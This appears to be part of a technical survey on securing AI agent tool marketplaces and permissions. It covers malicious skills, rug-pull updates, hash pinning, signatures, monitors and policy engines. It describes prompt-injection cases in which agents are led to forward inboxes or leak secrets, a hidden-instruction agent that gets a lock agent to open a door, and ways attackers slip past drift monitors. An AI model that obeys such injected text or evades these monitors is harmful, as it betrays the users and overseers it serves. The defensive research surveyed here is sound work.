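### Skill marketplaces in 2026

In early 2026, attackers exploited open listing on a large scale in ClawHub, a marketplace for skills. ClawHub's skills are for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. A skill contains reusable instructions and often scripts, which the agent runs with whatever access it already has. Publishers needed one file and a GitHub account at least a week old.

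The security company Koi Security disclosed the campaign, known as ClawHavoc, on February 1. Its first audit found that 341 of 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious (*ASTELD*, 2026). Within days, another group of analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, and inflated download counts and ratings to appear higher in the listings. The skills stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. All twelve accounts had met the marketplace's requirements, and nothing distinguished them in advance from the accounts of honest newcomers.

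ClawHub has since added checks. By March 2026, it was using VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, and a scanner based on a language model. In June, *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) recorded another scanner, SkillSpector, and five checks in which a language model rates matters such as the installation method "OK", "Note" or "Concern".

*MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub, Skills.sh and Skills Directory, even though all three already had or claimed to have security checks. In July and August 2026, Pandey, Singh and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, and judged 5.4% malicious or suspicious (*Beyond Maliciousness*, 2026). About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were hacking tools that their authors openly published as such. The 5.4% rate is lower than the rate in Koi Security's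 audit, but the samples and methods differ too much to attribute the difference to ClawHub's new checks. Pandey and colleagues also found no documented requirement that anyone review a skill before ClawHub publishes it.

Skills can be taken over too. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that linked to seven abandoned repositories, which a stranger could reclaim. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out. ClawHub is less exposed because it distributes its own copy of each skill, and the researchers recommended that the other marketplaces do the same.

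### Open listing, scanning and human review

| Approach | Catches | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open listing with proof of name | Strangers publishing under someone else's name | Malicious publishers with their own accounts | Little for the registry, but users must judge safety themselves |
| Automated scanning | Known malware, common coding flaws, leaked credentials | Disguised code and many harmful instructions in plain language | About a cent or less per item in one test, plus time spent on false alarms |
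| Human review | Behavior that doesn't fit the tool's stated purpose | Whatever the reviewer lacks the time or training to notice | Skilled labor that grows with every submission |

With open listing, users tend to choose tools by popularity, which is a poor guide. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code. Pandey and colleagues got mixed results for skills. On ClawHub, 4.6% of skills in the least downloaded group showed signs of a threat, compared with 2.0% in the most downloaded group. On skillsmp, which counts stars instead of downloads, the rate did not fall as popularity rose.

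Scanning takes few resources, but scanners often disagree. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five of them on 27,111 skills. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one, and just 33 by all five. ClawHub's own scanner flagged 42% of the skills it examined, so many that its warnings give users little help in choosing.

Many of those warnings may be false alarms that more context would resolve. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to compare flagged skills with the projects around them, including their documentation and some of their code. For example, a skill that reads login details makes sense in a project for managing accounts. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 still looked suspicious after the comparison. The analysis cost about one cent per case, or a fifth of that when the system could reuse earlier processing. But an attacker can write a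 convincing project around a malicious skill. The sample also left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place, so the result doesn't show that malicious skills are rare there.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones in *MalSkillBench*. For most of the malicious skills, they had confirmed the harmful behavior by running the skill in an isolated environment. The strongest tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks that used malicious code, but it performed far worse when the attack consisted of written instructions to the agent. Some tools borrowed from other fields flagged nearly every skill, including up to 3,979 of the 4,000 benign ones.

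The paper's results also show that a narrow test can overstate how well a scanner works. Of the 703 malicious skills collected from real marketplaces, 81% came from two accounts. VirusTotal ranked at the top on this group alone but near the bottom in the wider test, where the share it caught was 66 percentage points lower. A marketplace that tunes its scanner to the last campaign may therefore miss malicious skills in the next one.

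Accuracy also depends on the kind of flaw. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 165. The scanner was correct in 39 of 42 findings about software components without a fixed version, but in only 7 of 42 about flaws that let an attacker run commands. A registry could therefore act automatically on the first kind of finding and send the second to a person. Borderline verdicts also need human review. When Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 skills again, they got the same verdict 84% of the time, and most changes affected skills close to the threshold. If a registry rejected submissions on such verdicts alone, a publisher who narrowly failed might pass by submitting the same skill again.

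People can resolve many of these cases, but the work takes time. For *MalSkills*, two researchers with security experience examined all 620 skills that their scanner had flagged and confirmed 400. Pandey and colleagues read every file in 140 skills that their scanner had marked as benign and found no missed threat, which puts the likely miss rate below about 2.1%. In *Technical Report*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but didn't have time to review everything their detectors had flagged. Marketplaces have even more to review. Guo and colleagues cite a rise in submissions on major skill platforms from under 50 a day to over 500 within weeks. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathered 414,733 marketplace records for MCP servers. Many servers appear in more than one marketplace,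 but even a fraction of that number would be too many for a small team to read in full.

Even a perfect search for malice would miss skills that are dangerous without being malicious. Pandey and colleagues separately rated how much damage each skill could do with the access it used. Of the 1,621 skills in their two highest categories, 1,306 showed no sign of malicious intent. Skill authors can list the tools that a skill uses, but only 770 of 6,061 did so, and 457 of those lists understated what the skill could do. A skill that runs commands may be acceptable on a test machine but too dangerous on one that holds customer records. The company that installs the skill has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, because the people who run a public registry don't know where the skill will be used.

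## Checks after a tool is listed

An approval applies to a tool as it was when it was reviewed. The publisher can later rewrite the description or release new code, and the code can pick up a new version of a dependency. If the tool relies on a remote service, the operator can change that service without changing anything on the user's machine.

A rug pull can come late, as it did with the email tool postmark-mcp in 2025. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool had fifteen clean releases before an update made it secretly copy the messages it handled to an outsider.

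### How often tools change

Publishers change their tools so often for ordinary reasons that a reviewer can't treat each change as an attack. On the servers that *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) covers, publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official MCP Registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, about 11.9% of entries changed and 3.3% got a new description. These descriptions are the registry's own summaries of at most 100 characters. The tool descriptions that a model reads may change at a different rate.

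Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most would catch only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by, and about half of the changes were on newly arrived servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes and sweeping the whole catalog from time to time. In the last month of the study, rechecking on hash changes would have triggered about 39 checks a day.

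A tool's behavior can change even when its server's version is fixed. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers for eleven weeks, with every server held at an exact version. Seven tools began to respond differently. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates. A tool that recommends AWS documentation drifted until its answers reached the maximum difference from the originals on the researchers' scale by day 55. The other three returned error messages in a new form after a reinstallation, because their software kit accepted two major versions of the same validation library. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the seven.

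### Pinning a definition

Pinning a tool means storing a hash of its approved definition and comparing later definitions with it. The host can do this without the publisher's help:

1. The host fetches the tool list and shows a person the definition of each new tool.
2. When the person approves a tool, the host computes a hash of the definition and stores it.
3. Whenever the host fetches the list again, it computes the hash again.
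4. If the two hashes match, the host passes the definition to the model. If they differ, it withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

In a company, the registry could store the hash, so that one review would cover every agent.

The protection depends on which parts of the tool's definition are hashed. The developer jkelly-dev1 tested this in *hardened-mcp-server* with eight malicious changes and three harmless ones. Hashing only the tool's name and description, which approval windows typically show, caught one or two of the malicious changes, depending on how the program cleaned up the text first. Hashing the whole definition caught seven. One change that only the full hash caught was a marking that copies a secret token into a message header, where every intermediate server can read it.

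Hashing the whole unmodified definition also raised an alarm for all three harmless changes. Sorting the fields and resolving internal references before hashing reduced these false alarms to one, and the hash still caught seven attacks. No method caught the eighth, in which the attacker edited a document on another site that the input schema linked to and left the definition itself unchanged. The test used only a few constructed cases, so it shows which gaps exist but not how often attackers use them.

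Many of the hidden changes had no effect on the two models that jkelly-dev1 tried, but one did. When the altered schema included a parameter whose default was an outside collection address, Claude Opus 5 refused the task in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six, omitting the outside address but sending a ticket number that the approved schema did not include. A company that relies on the model to notice such changes would therefore get different protection depending on the model's vendor.

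A pin also catches a change only when the host fetches the tool list again. Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires servers to attach a caching time, called ttlMs, to each tool list, which limits how long the client may reuse the list. A malicious server can choose a long caching time to delay the check. In a simulation with a tool call every 30 seconds and a caching time of five minutes, nine calls were at risk before the host noticed the change. Capping the caching time at one minute reduced this to one call. Fetching the list before every call reduced it to zero but required an extra request each time.

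A hash identifies only the text of a definition, so a rogue server can pass the check by copying an approved definition exactly. The host should therefore store each pin under the server's address or launch command, taken from the host's own configuration, and ignore the name that the server reports.

### Signed definitions in ETDI

A pin shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. A digital signature can show whether the change came from the publisher. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures to MCP through an "Enhanced Tool Definition Interface". Two of the three also designed the administrator-run registry described earlier.

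In ETDI, the publisher uses a private key to sign the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and list of required permissions. Any change to these requires a new version and a new signature. The client gets the matching public key from a trusted source, such as a key registry or the host application, and uses it to check the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. The client then compares the definition with the one the user last approved.

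| What the client finds | What the client does |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid signature | Rejects the tool, or hides it or shows a warning if the policy allows |
| Valid signature on a new tool | Asks the user for approval |
| Same version, same hash | Continues without asking |
| Same version, different hash | Logs possible tampering and asks for approval again |
| Newer version | Asks for approval of the new version |
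| Older version | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to policy |

If the definition passes, the client stores its version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

Signature checks stop simple impersonation. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, an attacker copies a document scanner, including its description and the publisher's name, "TrustedSoft Inc." The attacker can't produce TrustedSoft's signature, so the client rejects the copy.

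An attacker could exploit two of the cases in the table. ETDI's rule forbids changing a definition without changing its version number, but a hurried user can still approve such a change. The sample code also accepts an older version unless someone adds a policy against it, so an attacker who controls the server could bring back a version with a known flaw by presenting its old, genuinely signed definition.

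A dishonest publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's key, can sign a harmful new version of a tool. The user is then asked to approve it, which helps only if the user examines what changed. In an extended form of ETDI, a separate identity provider issues a token for each tool version and can revoke it, which at least provides a central way to withdraw a compromised tool.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that ETDI needs careful key management, slows down calls and could burden users with approval requests. They published sample code but no measurements of ETDI's speed or of how many attacks it stops. Its benefits depend on wide adoption, and MCP still doesn't require tool definitions to be signed. A proposal to make servers publish a hash for every tool was still open in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). In *MCPS*, Sharif (2026) put forward a separate draft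 for signed definitions and revised it in August. Companies can already check definitions for changes at a gateway. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification, for example, defines a "drift alert" for a tool whose schema no longer matches the stored one.

### Same description, different service

Suppose a company approves a remote tool called convert_currency, with the signed description "Converts an amount at today's exchange rate." Months later, an attacker takes over the service and adds 3% to every result. The description, version and signature are unchanged, so the client's signature and hash checks still pass, and an agent that should pay a supplier €10,000 pays €10,300.

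ETDI has an optional defense against changes to the service behind a tool's definition. The publisher can include a hash of the service's API contract, which formally describes the requests the service accepts and the responses it returns. If the contract changes, so does the hash. But the dishonest converter still takes an amount and returns a number, so its contract and hash stay the same.

Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull has the same difficulty. A user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that may use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks later, still labeled "v1.0", the tool begins to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload what it finds. If the tool's definition and contract are unchanged, it will pass ETDI's comparison. An enforced permission that denies the tool access to the documents would stop it, but a signature would not.

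The description may also have been wrong from the start. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that an automated check of 2,214 servers found widespread mismatches between descriptions and code, including side effects that the description didn't mention. jkelly-dev1 notes that a pin proves only that a tool is unchanged, not that it is safe, so pinning a tool with a wrong description just preserves the mismatch.

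### Replaying old requests

One way to catch the dishonest currency converter is to send it requests with known answers. Chen and colleagues' ProbeID system sends a tool up to 512 test requests at approval and records the responses. Before a later use, it repeats a secret random selection of those requests. It measures how much the new responses differ from the old ones, ignoring details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and refuses the tool if the difference is too large.

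The number of requests matters because an attacker may alter only some of a tool's answers. If the tool answers a fraction *f* of requests differently, the chance that *m* random requests include at least one of those is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. If it alters one answer in twenty, 8 requests have a 34% chance of revealing the change and 32 have an 81% chance.

ProbeID can accept an altered tool because it tolerates small differences that might be noise. In one test, it accepted 14 of 22 local tools that altered one answer in twenty. The researchers then devised stricter rules, which refused every replacement that differed from the record by more than the tool's normal variation. One of these rules also refused every legitimate update that changed the tool's answers, so an administrator would have to record new responses after each such update.

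Chen and colleagues also ran an agent on 16 tasks, using servers whose tools they had secretly altered. The agent received at least one false value in 15 of the tasks without ProbeID and in nine with it. ProbeID refused none of the unaltered tools in 269 checks. The agent appeared to complete its tasks equally well in every condition, so tracking task completion alone would not have revealed the altered tools.

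Two tools accounted for all the remaining false values. One worked on data that the agent had created earlier in the task, but the test requests never created any such data. The other accepted only seven distinct test requests, and none of them triggered the change.

The same method can pick out the genuine tool when impostors have copied its description. With eight impostors, ProbeID chose correctly 95.6% of the time, and the better of two methods that relied on descriptions did so about 11% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Chen and colleagues prove that, with *N* candidates, the chance of a wrong choice is at most *δ* if the number of independent random requests satisfies

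*m* > (2/*γ*²) · ln(2*N*/*δ*).

Here *γ* is the smallest average gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between how far an impostor's answers and the genuine tool's answers are from the recorded ones. For a gap of 0.5 and a 5% risk of error, 9 candidates require 48 requests each and 90 candidates require 66 each. Halving the gap to 0.25 raises the number much more, to 189 each for 9 candidates. An attacker therefore gains more from one close imitation than from many crude ones.

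A full ProbeID check of a slow remote tool can take minutes. Each test request runs the tool, so ProbeID is unsafe for tools that send payments or delete files unless the check uses an isolated copy. It also can't detect a tool that returns correct answers while sending a copy of the data elsewhere, as postmark-mcp did.

### Watching tools in use

A monitor can instead learn from the tool's ordinary responses, which avoids extra calls. Rostamzadeh and colleagues built one, SHIELD, and tested it on servers that respond correctly for the first several calls and then falsify or withhold results. SHIELD first checks for missing fields and for empty results where earlier ones had content. It then compares numbers and record counts with their earlier ranges. A third stage can ask a language model whether a response is plausible, but the main results come from the first two stages.

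Across six models and 360 tasks, the attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time without SHIELD and 42.7% with it. The rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8% for browser tasks, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% for managing code repositories, because large and varied responses make it harder to establish what is normal. SHIELD also did poorly when a server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price, and these attacks still succeeded 74.0% of the time.

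The false-alarm rate averaged 7.7% and ranged from 1.0% to 15.5% depending on the type of attack tested. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call this low, but if false alarms were independent, a session of 15 legitimate calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one. An attacker can also alter results gradually, so that each one stays within the expected range, or falsify them from the first call, so that SHIELD learns the wrong baseline.

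SHIELD receives only what a tool returns. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a monitor that also records what a tool does, including connecting to new domains, writing new files, reading sensitive files and starting new processes. A language model compares this activity with the tool's earlier behavior and description, and rates the drift from 1 to 5. Its instructions don't treat change alone as malicious, and they reserve high ratings for behavior that conflicts with the description or has risky side effects. The monitor could catch the wallpaper tool when it opens financial documents. It is less useful for a remote service, because the user's computer can't record what happens on someone else's machine.

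Such monitoring detects bad behavior but does not necessarily prevent it. Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or a sandbox (a confined environment in which a program runs) to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

### Trust scores

A tool can become riskier without changing if someone discovers a flaw in a component it uses. The registry that Narajala and colleagues designed therefore recalculates each tool's trust score as new information arrives. The score depends on how current the tool's version is, how serious the known flaws in its components are, whether attackers are exploiting any of those flaws, and how well the vendor has fixed past ones. The registry finds the flaws by comparing the tool's list of components with public vulnerability databases.

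The designers left the formula and its weights to future work. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much the weights matter. It rates three inputs from 0 to 100 and takes their weighted average. Tool A is up to date and its vendor fixes flaws quickly, but one of its components has a serious flaw. Tool B is older and its vendor is slower to fix flaws, but its components have almost no known flaws.

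| | Version | Dependencies | Patching record | Score with weights of 40%, 20%, 40% | Score with weights of 20%, 60%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 100 | 40 | 90 | 84 | 62 |
| Tool B | 60 | 95 | 60 | 67 | 81 |

A policy that requires a score of at least 75 would admit only Tool A under the first set of weights and only Tool B under the second. If the other two inputs split the remaining weight equally, the ranking reverses once the weight on dependencies exceeds about 39%.

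An average can also hide an urgent problem in a single rating. Tool A would still score 76 under the first set of weights, and remain available, if its dependency rating fell to 0. A separate rule that blocks any tool with a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting would avoid this.

None of the score's inputs measures whether the publisher is honest. A new malicious tool with no outside components would have no known flaws to lower its score. Credit for being up to date can even favor an attacker, since the harmful version of postmark-mcp was the newest when it came out. The score is better suited to detecting neglected software than tool squatting.

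### Evidence for what an agent can do

An agent's description may also claim skills that the agent lacks or has lost since an update. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry in which such claims come with evidence. Each version of an agent has a manifest that lists its capabilities, permissions and dependencies. The registry stores each manifest under the manifest's hash, so nobody can replace it with a changed one unnoticed.

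A separate evidence record supports a claim such as "reviews code for security flaws". It identifies the exact version and manifest hash, and includes the test method, inputs, settings and results so that others can repeat the test. Evidence for one version doesn't carry over to an update. The registry also permanently logs when and why a version was deprecated, retired or revoked, and stops offering retired or revoked versions to those looking for an agent.

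Pautsch and colleagues have so far tested only how well the system finds a suitable agent. They registered eight agents with overlapping skills and wrote 24 requests, each with one best match. Searching the agents' descriptions ranked the right agent first 83.3% of the time and took about half a second. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, it ranked the right agent first 73.6% of the time and took 101 seconds, though it placed that agent in the top three slightly more often. The researchers observed that some agents misrepresented their abilities and plan to test whether requiring stronger evidence can expose this.

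Interviews are weak evidence because the agent describes itself. Repeatable tests are stronger, but AgentHub makes outside confirmation of the results optional, so a publisher could submit only the tests that its agent passes. A remote agent's operator could also replace its language model without publishing a new manifest, and the old evidence would still appear to apply.

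## Permission rules and where they are enforced

Someone has to decide which payments the finance agent may make, and software has to block the others. This is true even if a registry identifies the agent and the payment tool, and the agent is very good at paying invoices.

### The access decision

Each time an agent wants to use a tool, the system makes an access decision. The decision depends on the agent *g*, the tool *t*, the action *x* (such as "read" or "pay"), the arguments *v* (the values the agent sends, such as an amount and an account number) and the context *c* (such as the time of day or the agent's earlier calls). A strict system uses this function:

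permit(*g*, *t*, *x*, *v*, *c*) = registered(*g*) ∧ registered(*t*) ∧ (some allow rule matches) ∧ (no deny rule matches)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all four conditions must hold. The system refuses any call that no rule covers. Forgetting a rule therefore blocks work instead of creating a security gap. One deny rule overrides any number of allow rules, so an administrator can forbid a call without first finding every rule that might permit it.

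Narajala and colleagues use nearly the same function, and their context can include a task's priority or the current threat level. But the access request doesn't contain the arguments, so their summarizer policy can't restrict which documents an agent summarizes.

### Four ways to write a permission

Suppose a company wants its finance agent to read any invoice but to pay only those below €5,000. The table shows how four common types of rule handle this.

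| Type | The finance agent's permission | Covers the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow list | finance_agent may use read_invoice and pay_invoice | No |
| Role-based rule | The role "accounts payable" may use both tools, and finance_agent has that role | No |
| Attribute-based rule | Any agent in the finance department may use read_invoice, and may use pay_invoice if the amount is below €5,000 | Yes |
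| Capability | finance_agent holds one token for reading invoices and another for payments below €5,000 | Yes |

An allow list is easy to read, but each finance agent needs its own, while one role covers them all. Neither restricts the invoice amount. The company could build a second tool, pay_small_invoice, whose code rejects amounts above a limit, and permit only that one. This works for a single limit but becomes unmanageable if every department has its own limit.

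An attribute-based rule compares facts about the agent, the tool, the request and the situation, and is only as reliable as those facts. For instance, if agents state their own department, any agent can claim to work in finance.

A capability is an unforgeable token that carries a permission. The payment tool checks the token's signature and the limit written in it, and doesn't need to look up the agent. Like a stolen JWT, a stolen capability still works if the tool accepts it from anyone who presents it.

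As written here, both the attribute-based rule and the capability would let the agent settle a €20,000 invoice in five payments of €4,000. To prevent this, the system has to keep a running total and treat it as part of the context.

### Rules on arguments

Granting permission per tool is too coarse because the same tool can serve both the user and an attacker. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a to-do email. The tasks are to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

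The Progent system allows the agent to read only the latest 20 emails and to send Slack messages only to the user. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks it from forwarding the emails. If the agent could message anyone on Slack, an attacker could ask it to send the summary to someone other than the user.

A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool when the arguments meet set conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. For example, a rule can allow pay_invoice when the amount is below 5,000. For each call, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool first, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it blocks the call. By default it then tells the agent why and asks it to continue the user's task another way.

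These rules work best on structured values. The Slack rule, for example, checks the recipient but lets the agent write anything in the message. The rules also cannot stop an attacker who only wants the agent to make a different legitimate choice. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks from their tests because the attacks steered the agent toward another genuine hotel, and booking that hotel is the kind of call the task requires.

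### Rules on combinations of calls

An agent may need to read confidential files and to send email. A policy that checks each call separately may permit both, and the agent can then email a confidential file to a stranger. To prevent this, a company needs a rule that covers the combination of the two calls.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets policies refer to an agent's earlier actions in the session, as well as to its identity, the tool's attributes, the arguments and the destination. A small client in the agent's software reports each tool call to a central server, which allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person for review. The server can use fixed rules or a language model to decide. Connecting an agent takes about ten lines of code, and one server can manage agents on several machines. The paper reports no tests of AgentGuard's security, accuracy or speed, and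 leaves protection for multi-agent systems to future work.

A rule about the session's history can be too broad. An agent that read a confidential file in the morning might be unable to send any email in the afternoon. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE that tracks which earlier events could have influenced each action. Their main example works like this:

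1. A user asks an agent to summarize a supplier's document and email the summary.
2. The agent reads the document, which contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an outside address. FORGE marks the document as untrusted.
3. The agent follows the instruction and reads a confidential file, which FORGE marks as sensitive.
4. The agent tries to email an outside address. Because the email may depend on both files, it inherits both marks.
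5. A rule denies any outgoing message with both marks, and FORGE blocks the email.

The policy's author writes the rule in Datalog, a logic language first developed for databases:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

One rule denies an action that sends something outside the company if untrusted input may have influenced the action and the action may carry a secret. Further rules pass these two properties from one event to the next, however long the chain.

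FORGE can't observe which parts of a conversation the model used, so it assumes that each message from the model depends on the entire history it received. This avoids missed leaks but also blocks harmless messages. In the example, once the agent had read both files, it couldn't email a client to arrange lunch.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar monitor, SEAgent, whose rules refer mainly to labels. Each tool has five labels, including whether its output is private and how much harm the tool could do. One rule blocks the email tool if highly sensitive personal data has flowed to it from another tool. FORGE's rule would let a user send a confidential file to an outside lawyer as long as nothing untrusted had influenced the request, whereas SEAgent's rule would block such an email even if the user had asked for it.

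SEAgent is looser in other respects. It allows any call that no rule matches, and a specific rule takes precedence over a general one even if the general one denies the call. A user who responds to a warning with "Always allow this pattern" creates such a specific rule. Allowing by default also makes small mistakes dangerous. One of SEAgent's deny rules, as printed in the paper, refers to the label "integrality" instead of "integrity". A system that treated the unknown label as a failed match would skip the rule and allow the call.

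### Rules that span several agents

Ji and colleagues also demonstrate an attack in which one agent exploits another's permissions. A user installs a web-search agent from an outside source. The agent contains hidden instructions to ask the household's smart-lock agent to open the front door before each search. The search agent has no permission to use the lock, but the lock agent does, and it opens the door when asked.

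Checking the lock agent's own permissions doesn't help, because it is allowed to open the door. The lock agent is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate permissions for a party who lacks them. SEAgent records messages between agents as well as tool calls. Its rule denies every path from an unverified agent to a tool above the lowest sensitivity level, however many agents are in between. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this defense in a case study because they found no large benchmark for such attacks.

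Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger multi-agent test of FORGE, without an attacker, on a system that investigates the side effects of drugs. Agents needed a supervisor's approval and a user with the right role to retrieve drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. When only prompts stated these requirements, the agents made 40 unauthorized requests in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were correct in both cases. FORGE increased the average trial time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because agents were refused, requested approval and tried again.

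Shi and colleagues tested Progent by attacking a multi-agent system with a coordinator and six specialist agents for work such as banking and email. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Because all the agents worked for one user, the researchers applied a single policy to the whole group, so the test doesn't show whether rules can stop one agent from misusing another's permissions.

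### Test results

Progent, FORGE and SEAgent were all tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which tool results contain injected instructions. Shi and colleagues also used ASB, a benchmark with ten other agent scenarios. Ji and colleagues measured ordinary performance on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks without attacks.

| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the rules | Legitimate work, without and with the rules | Delay |
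|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same share of tasks completed | No figures |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3%, 3.9% | About the same share of tasks completed | No figures |
| FORGE | AgentDojo | 14.1%, 0.9% | 83.7%, 62.5% of tasks completed | About 1.8 seconds per run |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1%, 0% | See next row | See next row |
| SEAgent | API-Bank | No attacks | Correct tool calls changed by −8 to +4 percentage points, depending on the number of tools | From 2.8 seconds faster to 0.7 seconds slower per task |
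| AgentGuard | None | No figures | No figures | No figures |

The starting rates differ partly because the tests used different agents. In the FORGE test, for example, the agent already had a simple defense that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Readers therefore can't use the table to rank the systems.

The FORGE test shows most clearly how strict rules can keep an agent from completing its tasks. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on the same monitor, and the choice of policy affected the results far more than the software that enforced it. One policy refused important actions whenever the agent had untrusted text in its context. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 33.2% of its tasks. The other policy, the one in the table, checked whether the user had asked for the action and where details such as the recipient had come from. Slightly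 more attacks succeeded under this policy, but the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks.

SEAgent's perfect score on AgentDojo calls for some caution for the same reason. One of its rules blocks consequential actions after the agent has received unverified outside text, much like FORGE's stricter policy. On API-Bank, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would end the false alarms but would also mean trusting text that anyone can edit.

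The tests also include a per-tool filter, in which a language model picks the tools for each task and the agent can use no others. In Palumbo and colleagues' test, this filter cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 3.1%, but the task completion rate fell from 83.7% to 73.4%. It is a useful defense and took less work than FORGE's finer rules. Shi and colleagues found that Progent did better than a filter of this kind on both measures.

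Enforcing rules can also help an agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues turned an airline's customer-service rules into Datalog and tested three models that also had the rules in their prompts. When FORGE enforced the rules, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, because agents often corrected themselves after it blocked a mistake and explained why. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse.

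Permission decisions take little time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, and SEAgent's policy checks averaged 3 to 6 milliseconds in a separate multi-agent test. Agents lose more time when they have to redo their reasoning after a refusal.

### Policies written by a language model

Nobody could write Progent's Slack rule in advance, because the agent learns the user's Slack name only during the task. A fixed policy broad enough for every task would leave room for many attacks. Shi and colleagues therefore have a language model write a policy for each task:

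1. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model writes an initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need a change. It doesn't see the tool's result at this point, so an instruction in that result can't influence the decision.
3. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
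4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by a fixed procedure, compares the new policy with the old one.
5. If the new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't, Progent adopts it. Otherwise someone, or a preset rule, must approve it.

Progent adopts a new policy automatically only if the current policy already permits every call the new one would permit. Lowering the finance agent's limit from €5,000 to €2,000 meets this condition, but raising the limit or adding a supplier doesn't. An attacker who fools the model can get it to propose a broader policy, but the solver will detect the expansion. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

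The results depended on how those requests were handled. With the initial policy frozen, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. The 1.0% in the table comes from approving every request, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. Rejecting every request did slightly better, and manual review reduced the rate to zero. They assumed the manual reviewer had strong security awareness and would never, for example, let an agent send money to just anyone, so the careless-user result is more informative about everyday use. That result also held up fairly well when attackers targeted the policy model directly, for instance by telling it to allow all tools.

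Most of the remaining failures on ASB occurred because a malicious tool's name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate tool. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. A registry run by an administrator could provide a list of trusted tools, so permission rules may work better when malicious lookalikes have already been excluded at registration.

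*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also argues that Progent's hand-written policies remain error-prone and that injected text in a tool's result may cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver exposes such a change, but a user who approves everything will still let it through.

Companies can place fixed "generic" policies above the task policies the model writes. In the procedure Shi and colleagues describe, a call that the generic policy doesn't mention passes to the task policy, which may allow it, although they state that the combination never permits more than the generic policy alone. An administrator who wants a firm limit on payments must therefore write a rule that forbids payments above it.

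Palumbo and colleagues use a language model more cautiously. It can translate a company's written rules into Datalog before the system starts, but it doesn't change the rules while agents are working. They warn that the model may omit a condition, misstate one or invent a rule, so they check that every written requirement has a formal rule and every formal rule has a written source. This gives people a chance to correct the policy, but FORGE can't adapt it to an unexpected task.

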